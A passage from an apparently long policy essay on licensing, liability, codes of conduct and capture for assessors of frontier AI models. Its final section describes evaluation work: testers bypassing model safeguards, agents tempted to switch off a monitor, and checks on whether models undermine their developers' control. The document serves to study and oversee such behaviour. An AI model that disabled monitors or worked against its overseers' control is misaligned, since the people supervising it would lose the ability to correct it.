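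A licence for AI assessors would remove one of the reasons courts have given for refusing an occupation special treatment. But Choi thinks courts are using the wrong criteria. Medicine and law received special treatment before their own education and ethics were settled, and courts have refused it to other occupations that worked hard to resemble professions. Choi would instead ask whether the work involves so much uncertainty that it depends on judgement, whether bad outcomes are unavoidable, and whether society needs the service anyway.

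*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) applied this test to people who build AI models. Only the last condition was in doubt, because society did not yet depend on AI as it does on medicine. Choi would make these people strictly liable for now, so they would pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Later, courts could judge them by professional custom where the work still depends on judgement, and by reasonable care where experts agree on what to do.

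Assessors may fit the test better than builders do, because their work depends heavily on judgement, some mistakes are unavoidable, and a state that makes audits compulsory presumably considers them important.

Professional status would help claimants because a professional generally can't use a contract to escape a malpractice claim. But many of its other effects would help assessors. Many states won't hear a malpractice case unless a member of the profession certifies that it has merit. And if the profession has no custom on the disputed point, a claimant may lose because the defendant had no custom to depart from. For example, an assessor sued for giving a model only 50 attempts at a task could reply that no custom required 500.

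Juries can decide without expert testimony if the mistake is obvious, such as amputating the wrong arm. Testing the wrong version of a model might also count as an obvious mistake.

Accrediting a firm doesn't make its staff a profession, so an American jury would probably apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The firm could cite its compliance with ISO/IEC 42006 as evidence of that care, and claimants could cite any departure from it as evidence against the firm. Jurors could also conclude that the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 were too lenient.

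### When custom protects poor practice

The usual objection to judging professionals by custom is that a whole profession can be careless. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed their profession's custom by not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma. The Washington Supreme Court still found them negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless. Choi reports that most states declined to follow the decision, so having followed custom would still be a strong defence in much of the country. The accountants who didn't check whether McKesson & Robbins's stock existed could have made the same defence.

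Professionals may also be reluctant to testify against one another. This could be a particular problem in frontier AI, where anyone expert enough to criticise an assessment may hope to work for the firm that produced it or for its client.

Choi replies that lawsuits over custom force a profession to work out what its members actually do and which practices are unacceptable, and that this can gradually raise standards. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses Choi's later article and adds that the professional standard would give principles of AI ethics new legal weight. It also notes that AI modellers may face far more liability under ordinary reasonable care. Sharma doubts that a new standard of care would reform AI practice much without professional institutions and a change of culture.

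Courts may not always defer to a licensed profession's customs. Choi finds that they have become more willing to overrule the customs of licensed engineers as building science has improved. In one case about the spacing of roof rafters, a court found a stress calculation more persuasive than an architect's evidence of customary practice. If researchers learn to measure objectively how thorough an AI test was, licensed assessors could lose the courts' deference in the same way.

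### Ultramares and Caparo

Two famous cases limit who can sue a careless auditor. In the first, the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders and others. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the accounts and lost its money.

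In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against its borrower's auditors. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried that allowing such claims would expose auditors who made a careless mistake to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let a fraud claim go to trial, because an auditor who certifies accounts without genuine belief in them doesn't deserve the same protection.

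In the British case *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics business, and then took it over. Caparo said that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a group could supervise the company's managers, not to help investors decide which shares to buy. The judges considered whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

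A business that bought access to an AI model after reading a favourable audit summary would probably face the same problem, as would an investor in the developer. Many American states are a little more generous than New York was in 1931 and allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. But that group is hard to define when the summary is public.

In Illinois, liability may depend on the auditor's profession. State law generally protects licensed accountants from claims by anyone other than their clients, unless they committed fraud or knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. If a court treated an AI audit as an accounting service, this protection could cover an accounting firm but not a specialist evaluation lab that signed the same report.

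### People injured by a model that passed

*Ultramares* and *Caparo* were about lost money. The catastrophes in the Illinois Act involve deaths, injuries and damaged property, and courts are usually more willing to recognise a duty to strangers for those kinds of harm.

Many American courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The section covers people who take on work that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do that work carelessly, they can be liable for physical harm in any of three situations: their carelessness increased the risk, they took over a duty that their client owed to the victim, or somebody relied on their work. In the hospital example, the families could argue that the developer relied on the assessor's report when it released the model. An assessor that had only audited the developer's compliance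 could reply that it never promised to find out what the model could do.

English courts have held that some inspectors owe a duty to third parties and others do not. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector who had approved a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the cargo's owners, partly because such a duty would upset the way shipping already divided and insured its risks. On these precedents, the patients' families would have a better chance of succeeding than a hospital claiming for damaged equipment.

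The closest European example involves breast implants. The French manufacturer PIP, which the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed, filled them with industrial silicone. Patients argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud through surprise inspections or by reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, and left liability to national law. As Langenbucher recounts, Germany's highest civil court then found that TÜV had done its job, while French courts found it negligent and opened the way to compensation for thousands of victims. The German court later accepted that victims might have a claim, depending on the facts.

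A detailed standard can protect an accredited firm from liability as well as expose it. EU rules now require surprise visits to medical device manufacturers, so an auditing firm that skipped them would have a much weaker defence. An accreditor that wants AI auditing firms to be accountable in court should spell out the most important checks, such as confirming that the developer supplied the right model.

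### What an assessor can afford to pay

Even a claimant with a strong case may collect very little. Suppose a person with $5 million of insurance and a firm with $200 million are each responsible for a $1 billion loss, and neither has any other assets.

| | Person insured for $5 million | Firm insured for $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss covered if the assessor owes all $1 billion | 0.5% | 20% |
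| Share of the award covered if the assessor owes $100 million | 5% | 100% |

The second row matters because a court would probably blame the developer for most of the harm. In Illinois, a defendant who is less than 25% at fault usually owes only its own share of the damages, apart from medical costs. If the court put 10% of the blame on the assessor, a firm could pay that share in full, but an individual assessor still couldn't.

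Limited means also weaken deterrence. The most an assessor can expect to lose is

chance of having to pay × the smaller of the damages and what the assessor has

Suppose an extra month of testing costs $500,000 and lowers the chance of the $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The testing is worth doing, because it prevents $1 million of harm on average. But it reduces the firm's expected liability by at most $200,000 and the person's by at most $5,000, so neither would pay for it to reduce their liability alone. Even if every victim sued and won, an assessor would need at least $500 million at stake for the reduction in liability to cover the cost of the testing.

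Firms are therefore much better able to compensate victims, and somewhat easier to deter with the threat of damages. But a licensed person also has a career to lose, and may fear personal bankruptcy more than a firm's managers fear a claim against the firm.

Even when individuals are licensed, victims may be able to recover more than the assessor's $5 million. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the negligence of its employees at work. If the licensed assessor is an employee of the firm, victims can pursue the firm's $200 million too. The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so a firm that hired a freelance lead assessor could argue that it was responsible only for its own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong person. A licensing law could rule out that argument by making the firm liable for the negligence of anyone who signs a report in its name.

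Employment does not always protect the person who signed an assessment from personal liability. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a careless valuation of a house. The surveyor's employer went bankrupt and the insurance was gone, so the buyer sued the surveyor personally and won.

### Insurance and caps

An assessor's insurance may have lapsed by the time an AI system causes harm, which can be years after the report. Professional policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an assessor who retires needs to buy further cover for old work. Legal costs often come out of the same limit as compensation, so a $5 million policy could pay victims only $3 million after a case that cost $2 million to defend.

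If a firm had a 1% chance each year of causing a claim for its full $200 million, the insurance would cost at least $2 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. For a firm that does two audits a year, that adds at least $1 million to the cost of each. A good insurer might demand a second reviewer or refuse to cover a careless firm, which would restore some of the deterrence that insurance takes away.

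An accreditor can require a firm to have $200 million of cover, but insurers may not be willing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, while others have started to sell specialist cover. The researchers expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

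A cap on damages makes insurance easier to price. German law caps what a negligent auditor owes the company it audited. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany raised its caps and removed them for gross negligence. The new cap for the audit of a listed company is €16 million, less than 1% of the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard. According to Langenbucher, the reform still didn't give investors their own right to sue.

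A cap on AI assessors' liability would be easier to defend if the developer stayed liable for damages above it. The developer built the model, chose to release it and probably has far more money. But it shouldn't promise to pay the assessor's damages, because the assessor would then have little to fear from a careless report and another reason to keep the developer happy. American securities regulators don't consider an auditor independent if a client makes such a promise.

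### Strict liability or a safe harbour

Some scholars of finance want strict liability for "gatekeepers", the auditors, rating agencies and others whose approval gives companies access to investors. A court wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care meant, and the gatekeeper couldn't use its contract with the client to avoid claims from outsiders. Some versions limit the damages to a multiple of the fees the client pays. If the limit were ten times the fee, an AI assessor paid $1 million could owe up to $10 million without any proof that it was careless.

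Langenbucher argues that the idea works poorly for AI. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts, while AI assessors must interpret terms such as "fairness" that experts still define differently. Unclear rules make lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. Assessors often see only part of a system, although the public may assume that a certificate covers all of it. Assessors might also protect themselves by demanding precautions that cost more than they are worth.

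Strict liability could also make careful developers pay for reckless ones. Suppose half of an auditing firm's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a $200 million claim and the other half each have a 3% chance, but the firm can't tell them apart. It would have to charge every client $4 million to cover the risk, even though the expected cost of claims is $2 million for a careful client and $6 million for a reckless one.

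The objection about unclear rules is also partly an argument for strict liability, which doesn't require courts to define reasonable care. Choi supports strict liability for AI's builders in the short term. The stronger objection is that assessors have too little control. They can't redesign a model or stop its release, and they may never see the evidence that would have changed their minds. Langenbucher would rely more on accreditation, independence rules and public disclosure of testing methods.

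Brundage and colleagues worry that assessors already face too much legal risk. Most assessors have far less money than the developers they assess, and a single claim could far exceed their fees. They might sensibly refuse to assess the most dangerous systems, which most need assessment. A developer could also sue over an honest but critical report that hurt its sales or share price.

One proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Assessors would have to act in good faith, follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. The rule would also stop developers from suspending assessors' accounts for legitimate testing. Developers could promise much of this protection in contracts without waiting for legislation.

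Independent researchers need that part of the plan more than hired auditors do, because they often test systems without the company's permission. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) cites an outside auditor who called the law probably the biggest barrier to such work. The auditor feared that collecting data in breach of a website's terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court rejected that interpretation for research in 2020, but the worry persisted.

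For hired auditors, the hardest condition of the safe harbour is following best practices, because the field hasn't yet agreed on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their proposed "auditor of auditors" could define these practices, and they would let courts decide after a dispute whether an assessor had followed them. Until such a body exists, assessors may not know for sure before signing whether the safe harbour applies.

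Brundage and colleagues also insist that a safe harbour must not leave a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. California's original SB 813 could have come close to creating one, because it would have made developers of certified models harder to sue. If legislators had also protected the certifiers, someone injured by a certified model could have struggled to recover anything from either the developer or the certifier.

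## Codes of conduct, discipline and capture

A disciplinary body can stop a careless assessor from signing more reports before anybody has suffered a loss, whereas courts can award damages only afterwards. But it needs a code of conduct to enforce, people willing to report breaches, and enough independence from assessors and their employers to punish them.

### When the client wants silence

American engineers have one of the clearest rules for conflicts between a client and the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) makes public safety "paramount" in its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must also keep their clients' information confidential, except where the law or the code authorises or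 requires disclosure. NSPE is a voluntary society, but many state licensing boards have similar rules.

The society's ethics board has applied these rules to confidentiality agreements. In one case, a client hired an engineer to check the structure of an occupied apartment building before selling it, and the contract kept the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the client told the engineer that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes. The engineer warned the client that people could get hurt and mentioned the conversation in the report, but didn't tell the authorities. According to NSPE, the board found it unethical not to report the violations to them.

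The board was more lenient in a case about a bridge. An engineer hired to look for damaged pavement noticed a defect in a wall near where a police officer's car had crashed through and fallen into the river. The client asked the engineer to leave this out of the final report. The board accepted the omission because the engineer was only speculating and had no apparent expertise in structures. But the engineer had to keep the notes and check that the public agency followed up.

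AI assessors could often encounter results they lack the expertise to judge. A security specialist who sees a model give a plausible answer about a pathogen, for example, may have no idea whether the answer is dangerous. A good code would require the specialist to consult a biologist promptly, so that lack of expertise wouldn't excuse staying silent.

NSPE's code also lets an engineer seal a whole project only if the qualified engineer who prepared each technical part has signed that part. Under a similar rule for AI assessments, the biologist would sign the biology tests, and the lead assessor wouldn't have to vouch alone for work they can't check.

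Actuaries in the United States have a narrower duty, because the rule quoted by the Actuarial Standards Board covers other actuaries' misconduct, not dangers in general. An actuary who knows of an apparent, unresolved and material breach by another actuary should consider discussing it with them first. If they don't discuss it, or the discussion doesn't resolve it, they must report the breach to the profession's disciplinary body, unless that would break the law or reveal confidential information. In Britain, however, guidance from the IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, states that the duty to speak up still applies when an employment contract's confidentiality clause makes no exception for it.

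Medical codes are a less useful model, because a doctor's client is usually the person at risk. In its principles, the American Medical Association expects doctors to treat responsibility to the patient as paramount and to report incompetent or dishonest colleagues. Britain's General Medical Council forbids doctors to sign contracts that would stop them from raising concerns about patient safety, a rule that AI assessors could copy more directly.

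ForHumanity, the non-profit that certifies AI auditors, already has a code. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* puts the interests of humanity "above all else" and expects auditors to give up business if a client tries to coerce them. But auditors report coercion and misconduct mainly to their own firm's compliance officer and to ForHumanity's ethics committee, and have to tell a regulator only where the law requires it. The confidentiality rules don't clearly allow them to volunteer a warning.

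Suppose an auditor learns that a developer released a model even though its own tests suggested the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer won't withdraw it, and the audit contract forbids disclosure. The codes would lead to quite different results:

| Rule applied to the auditor | What the auditor would have to do |
|---|---|
| American engineers' code | Notify the developer and an appropriate authority |
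| American actuaries' duty to report | Nothing, unless another member of the profession broke the code, and even then not if reporting would reveal confidential information |
| British doctors' rule on contracts | Refuse to sign the contract in the first place |
| ForHumanity's code | Refuse to certify anything false, report misconduct internally, and tell a regulator if the law requires it |

Britain's AI assurance consortium doesn't seem to have published a draft code that would settle the question, though BCS says the code will cover behaviour, independence and accountability. The consortium's planned list of the information assessors need would be a good place to specify what they may pass on to the authorities. There is some demand for a code, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that four in five BCS members surveyed wanted recognised ethics training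 or certification in AI.

Even a strong code of conduct can't stop a developer from suing an auditor. Since 2016, American federal law has protected individuals from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection might not cover an auditor who reports a model that is dangerous but legal, and the developer could still try to sue for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that conflict with public policy, but few auditors would want to risk their savings on a court doing so.

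Legislators could solve most of this by making such contract terms unenforceable when an auditor confidentially reports a serious danger to a named agency. Standard contracts would also help, because an assessor who sees only one contract at a time can't easily tell whether a gagging clause is normal. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators generally negotiate separate contracts under strict confidentiality, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator is.

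### Do professionals report one another?

A duty to report suspect work doesn't guarantee that people will report it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Everyone Plays a Part* concludes that some actuaries are probably failing to do so. Some fear being sued, although the Academy found only one lawsuit against an actuary who had reported a colleague, and the court dismissed it.

Disciplinary bodies rarely punish professionals for failing to report a colleague, either. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2023* (2025) lists three alleged breaches of this kind. The board's *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) lists none among the 24 cases open during 2025.

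Actuaries do ask about the duty, though, and it came up in 31 of the 114 confidential requests for guidance that the board answered in 2025. Other requests came from actuaries whose managers were pressing them to sign defective filings or whose programme managers wanted a report changed. An AI profession could set up a similar advice line fairly cheaply, long before it was ready to run a tribunal. It would be particularly useful to assessors in small firms, who may have no independent colleague to ask.

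### From complaint to sanction

Procedures at American medical boards vary by state, but a case usually goes through these steps:

1. A patient, colleague, hospital or insurer complains, and staff check that the board has power over the matter.
2. Investigators collect records, interview witnesses and ask an expert whether the care was good enough.
3. The board closes the case, agrees a settlement with the doctor or files formal charges.
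4. If they don't settle, the board or an administrative judge holds a hearing.
5. The board chooses a sanction, such as a reprimand, a fine, supervised practice, suspension or revocation.
6. The doctor can appeal to a court.

A medical board can normally suspend a doctor before the hearing if patients are in immediate danger. A board that licenses AI assessors would want the same power over an assessor who was about to sign off a dangerous model.

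Many professions also put an outsider on the hearing panel. APEGA, which regulates engineers in Alberta, Canada, uses panels of three to five people, including a member of the public.

In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates actuaries, holds hearings and can counsel them privately, but it can only recommend discipline. The five organisations that actuaries belong to make the final decision under their own procedures, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline*. Two groups of fellow actuaries must therefore agree before a sanction takes effect.

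The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline received 19 new complaints in 2025, up from the six reported in its *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025). It closed nine cases in 2025. The chair and vice-chairs dismissed six without sending them to the full board, five with guidance. The full board counselled one actuary and recommended discipline for two.

The longer record is similar:

| Outcome, 1992–2025 | Cases | Share |
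|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 432 | 60% |
| Dismissed with guidance | 121 | 17% |
| Counselled | 90 | 13% |
| Mediated | 12 | 2% |
| Private reprimand recommended | 7 | 1% |
| Public discipline recommended | 54 | 8% |

That is 61 recommendations for discipline in 34 years, or fewer than two a year, though the academy alone has roughly 20,000 members. American medical boards discipline a few thousand doctors a year out of more than a million. That is still well below 1%, and most of those doctors keep their licences. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has repeatedly found that some states take serious action several times as often as others, and differences between their doctors can't easily explain the gap.

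A licence works less well as a bond when discipline is rare. The earlier example assumed that a disciplinary body revoked the licence in a fifth of its cases. If it acted in only 8.5% of them, as the actuarial board has, the chance of losing the licence over a bad report would fall from 2% to 0.85%, and the expected loss from about $21,000 to about $9,000. Many complaints are unfounded, and a body should act more often on reports that really are bad, which would raise both figures. But much of that discipline would stop short of taking away the right to practise, which would lower them.

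### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Individual discipline works best when investigators can establish what went wrong and who approved it. They could do both after two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on July 17, 1981.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and nuts on the rods held up each walkway separately. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter sets of rods, which were easier to assemble. One set would hang the upper walkway from the ceiling, and the other the lower walkway from the upper one.

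The nuts under the upper walkway carried the weight of one walkway in the first design and two in the second. Federal investigators found that even the first design would have held only about 60% of the load the city's building code required. The second design could hold roughly half as much as the first.

Jack Gillum was the engineer whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer. In 1985 an administrative judge rejected their attempt to blame the fabricator and found both men grossly negligent. Duncan had not done the calculations when he assured the architects that the change was safe. Missouri revoked both men's licences in 1986, along with their firm's permission to practise engineering, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges.

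The seal helped Missouri hold a named engineer responsible. But the licence hadn't made anyone check the connection, and the board took more than four years to revoke it. Both men reportedly went on to practise in other states, so a licence holder may be able to escape a ban by moving to another state, even if changing firms doesn't help. A system for AI assessors would need every state to honour the others' sanctions.

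### Punishing a whole firm

Missouri could close one engineering practice without leaving the state short of engineers. Closing a large audit firm does far more damage.

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen staff shredded documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission began to investigate. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it agreed to stop auditing listed companies. Andersen employed about 85,000 people worldwide, including 28,000 in the United States. Nearly all of them had nothing to do with Enron, but they lost their jobs or had to move to other firms.

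The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury poor instructions. By then the firm's clients and staff had left and it could not be rebuilt, whereas a board can restore a licence to someone it wrongly suspended.

Arthur Andersen's collapse also turned the Big Five accounting firms into the Big Four. By 2008 they audited 98% of American listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to the Government Accountability Office. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it avoid trial by paying $456 million and accepting a monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three big firms.

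Frontier AI assessment could have the same problem from the start. If only six firms can do the work, withdrawing accreditation from one removes a sixth of them. A regulator may tolerate bad work instead, which makes the threat of withdrawal hard to believe.

Smaller sanctions can make discipline more credible. After Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years, but let it keep existing ones. Under ForHumanity's code, if ForHumanity permanently bars a firm, the firm's directors can't hold similar positions at any other firm it licenses, so they can't start again under a new name. The barred firm's staff can presumably keep their own certificates.

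### Cheating on ethics exams

Licensed people working at registered firms have also cheated on the exams that were supposed to make them trustworthy.

In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over two kinds of misconduct. Some of its auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, including tests on ethics and integrity, and some had changed the link to a test to lower the pass mark. The firm had also obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff had improved the files before inspectors saw them.

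In 2022 EY paid a $100 million fine over cheating by its staff, at the time the SEC's largest fine against an audit firm. Over several years, 49 staff had sent or received answer keys for the ethics exams that accountants take to get a licence, and hundreds more had cheated on courses they needed to keep one. An employee had reported some of the cheating, but EY didn't correct a statement to the SEC that gave the impression it had no current problem. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over cheating that involved hundreds of people, including senior leaders. It also barred the firm's former head of audit from working at any registered firm.

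These cases count equally against licensing and accreditation. The entry requirement for licensing included an ethics exam, and an accreditor who checked the firms' training records would have seen hundreds of people with passing scores. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly relies on the certifier's evidence that auditors completed their training. The large accounting firms are also among the most likely to conduct frontier AI audits.

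A supervised practical exam would be harder to cheat on. The examiner could hide a different fault in each candidate's model, so a shared answer key would be useless. Writing new versions would cost more than reusing multiple-choice questions, but a profession with a few hundred members could probably afford it.

### Capture by the profession

Practitioners usually know best what good work looks like, so legislators often let them run the board that licenses them. Practitioners may then use the board to keep out competitors.

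Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began to offer cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

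In 1978, the US Supreme Court found that the National Society of Professional Engineers had broken antitrust law by banning competitive bidding in its code. The society argued that low prices would endanger the public. A future code for AI assessors could contain a similarly self-serving rule, such as one that allows only certified people to run even routine tests.

The usual safeguards are state supervision and more outsiders on the board, but there is little evidence that they work. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth found that state law required practitioners to hold a majority on about 85% of American licensing boards, so outsider majorities are fairly rare. Outsiders may also defer to the experts on the board.

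A profession can also be too lenient with its own members without keeping anyone out. The British government commissioned the Morris Review after Equitable Life, a large insurer, nearly collapsed because it couldn't afford the pension rates it had guaranteed. The review concluded in 2005 that the actuarial profession was too inward-looking, that its standards were weak, and that too few people outside it could challenge an actuary's advice. The Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants, took over the setting of actuarial standards in 2006.

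That removed an obvious conflict of interest but left open who would oversee the council, since an independent overseer can also grow too close to the industry. In 2018 another official review, led by John Kingman, found the council too consensual in its dealings with those it regulated and recommended replacing it.

### Capture by a few large firms

A large firm can capture its overseer through the overseer's staff, even without a seat on its board. KPMG got the confidential inspection lists partly by hiring people from the PCAOB, and one of the leakers was hoping for a job at the firm. When legislators created the PCAOB, they guarded against part of this danger by allowing only two of its five board members to be accountants, but the leaks came from its staff.

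Brundage and colleagues want outsiders on the board of their "auditor of auditors", a broad pool of qualified firms, and regular checks on whether a few firms are taking over the market. An overseer might also need cooling-off periods for its inspectors, although long ones would make inspectors harder to hire.

There is better evidence for outside oversight than for any particular mix of board members. Some countries used to bar the PCAOB from inspecting their audit firms. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of American-listed companies and found that those open to inspection were more willing to report serious problems at their clients. So the PCAOB seems to have improved audits even though one of the firms it inspected corrupted some of its staff.

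### Capture by AI developers

Developers train many of the people who can assess a frontier model, pay them in shares and often hope to hire them back. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. The rule for lead auditors can be hard to follow because people who leave a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. An auditor could also own part of a developer indirectly through an index fund.

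Developers also have influence over firms. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If a firm did only frontier audits and charged every client the same, it would need seven clients to keep each below 15% and 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to buy audits. A firm that charged one developer $1 million would need around $6.7 million of total revenue to meet a 15% limit, most of it from other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI. The academics they hope to recruit are less likely to depend on a developer's money, though some receive grants or free computing credits from developers.

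Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Pooling the money would weaken the link between an assessor and any one developer, but the developers could still have influence as a group. Gujarat's central fund came with random assignment and back-checks, and nobody has shown that pooling would work without them.

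Developers can also help to write the rules for assessors. In Britain, the advisory group led by techUK gives companies "building, buying and deploying AI" a voice throughout the consortium's work. Some of their input is useful, since developers know what access they can safely provide. None of the consortium's core members is a frontier developer, and that should remain true when the consortium decides what assessors may report.

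### Capture by sellers of credentials

A body that sells certificates has a reason to make them easy to get and to persuade legislators to make them compulsory. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) mainly warns that competing sellers will cut the quality of training and oversight to offer a cheaper and faster credential. This was a prediction rather than a finding, but similar things have happened elsewhere. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took business from the two larger credit-rating agencies, ratings became more generous and less informative.

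A single seller would avoid that competition but could have too much power. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) gives the organisation an unusual number of jobs: it writes the audit criteria, certifies individuals, licenses firms, sells licences to teach its courses, and inspects auditors' reports and working papers. Firms that use its schemes must employ auditors it has certified, and owe it fees when they earn revenue from the schemes. ForHumanity also campaigns for compulsory audits. It's a charity, so nobody takes the profits, but it would still lose income if it barred a busy firm.

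ForHumanity's code could also discourage criticism. Auditors must avoid behaviour that would discredit the organisation's mission, and mocking its employees counts as inappropriate. A disciplinary body for a whole profession shouldn't have rules that protect the seller of the credential.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors hoped to shape auditing policy as well as train and certify auditors, according to *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*, published by IAPP, which sells a competing credential.

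Faveri and colleagues want policymakers to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. This would stop sellers from competing below that minimum, but the sellers would probably be the first to advise on where to set it. Another safeguard is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The standard treats training and certifying the same candidates as a threat to impartiality that the body must control, but it still lets one organisation do both. A stricter rule would have one body teach, another write and mark the exam, and a third hear complaints. Nobody has tested this for AI assessors, and in such a small field the three bodies might struggle to find enough experts who don't already work for one of the others.

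## What each model offers frontier safety evaluations

Few organisations can do every part of a frontier assessment well, and probably no individual can. Brundage and colleagues want a full audit to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They also warn against judging a whole company by a test of one component. A model can cause harm inside the company that built it, even if the public never uses it.

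### What the work involves

A dangerous-capability test starts with a threat, such as a person with basic biology training trying to make a virus. Specialists break the threat into tasks and bypass the model's safeguards where they can. They give the model tools and many attempts, then compare its results with a threshold, such as what a novice could do with a search engine. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 in areas including long unsupervised tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

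A behaviour test checks what a model does when it has a reason to misbehave. An assessor might give an AI agent a goal, let it discover that switching off a monitor would help, and read its written reasoning. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, lists four things to examine at OpenAI: whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control of them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

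The review of security and internal controls is closer to an ordinary audit. Assessors find out who can copy the model, whether monitors cover every use of it inside the company, and who can delay a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, in which METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

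| Part of the assessment | Skills it needs | What a generalist lead could check | What the lead might have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological capability | Virology, laboratory practice, getting the best out of a model | Which version the team tested and how many attempts it made | Whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory |
| Hacking capability | Offensive security, software engineering | Whether the tasks ran properly and how the team scored them | Whether a better hacker would have got more out of the model |
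| Behaviour | Experimental design, machine learning | Whether the comparisons and statistics are sound | Whether the model would behave the same way outside a test |
| Security and internal controls | Information security, auditing, interviewing | Whether the company's records match what its staff say | Whether the security team missed a technical weakness |

### What one person could answer for

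A licensed lead assessor could reasonably take responsibility for the items in the third column and for choosing competent specialists. Much of this work requires general scientific judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". A licensing exam could test whether candidates spot mistakes like these.

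A system that licensed only the lead assessor would leave the firm to judge whether its biologist was competent. This would be true even if the biologist signed the virology part of the evaluation, as specialist engineers sign their own parts of a project.

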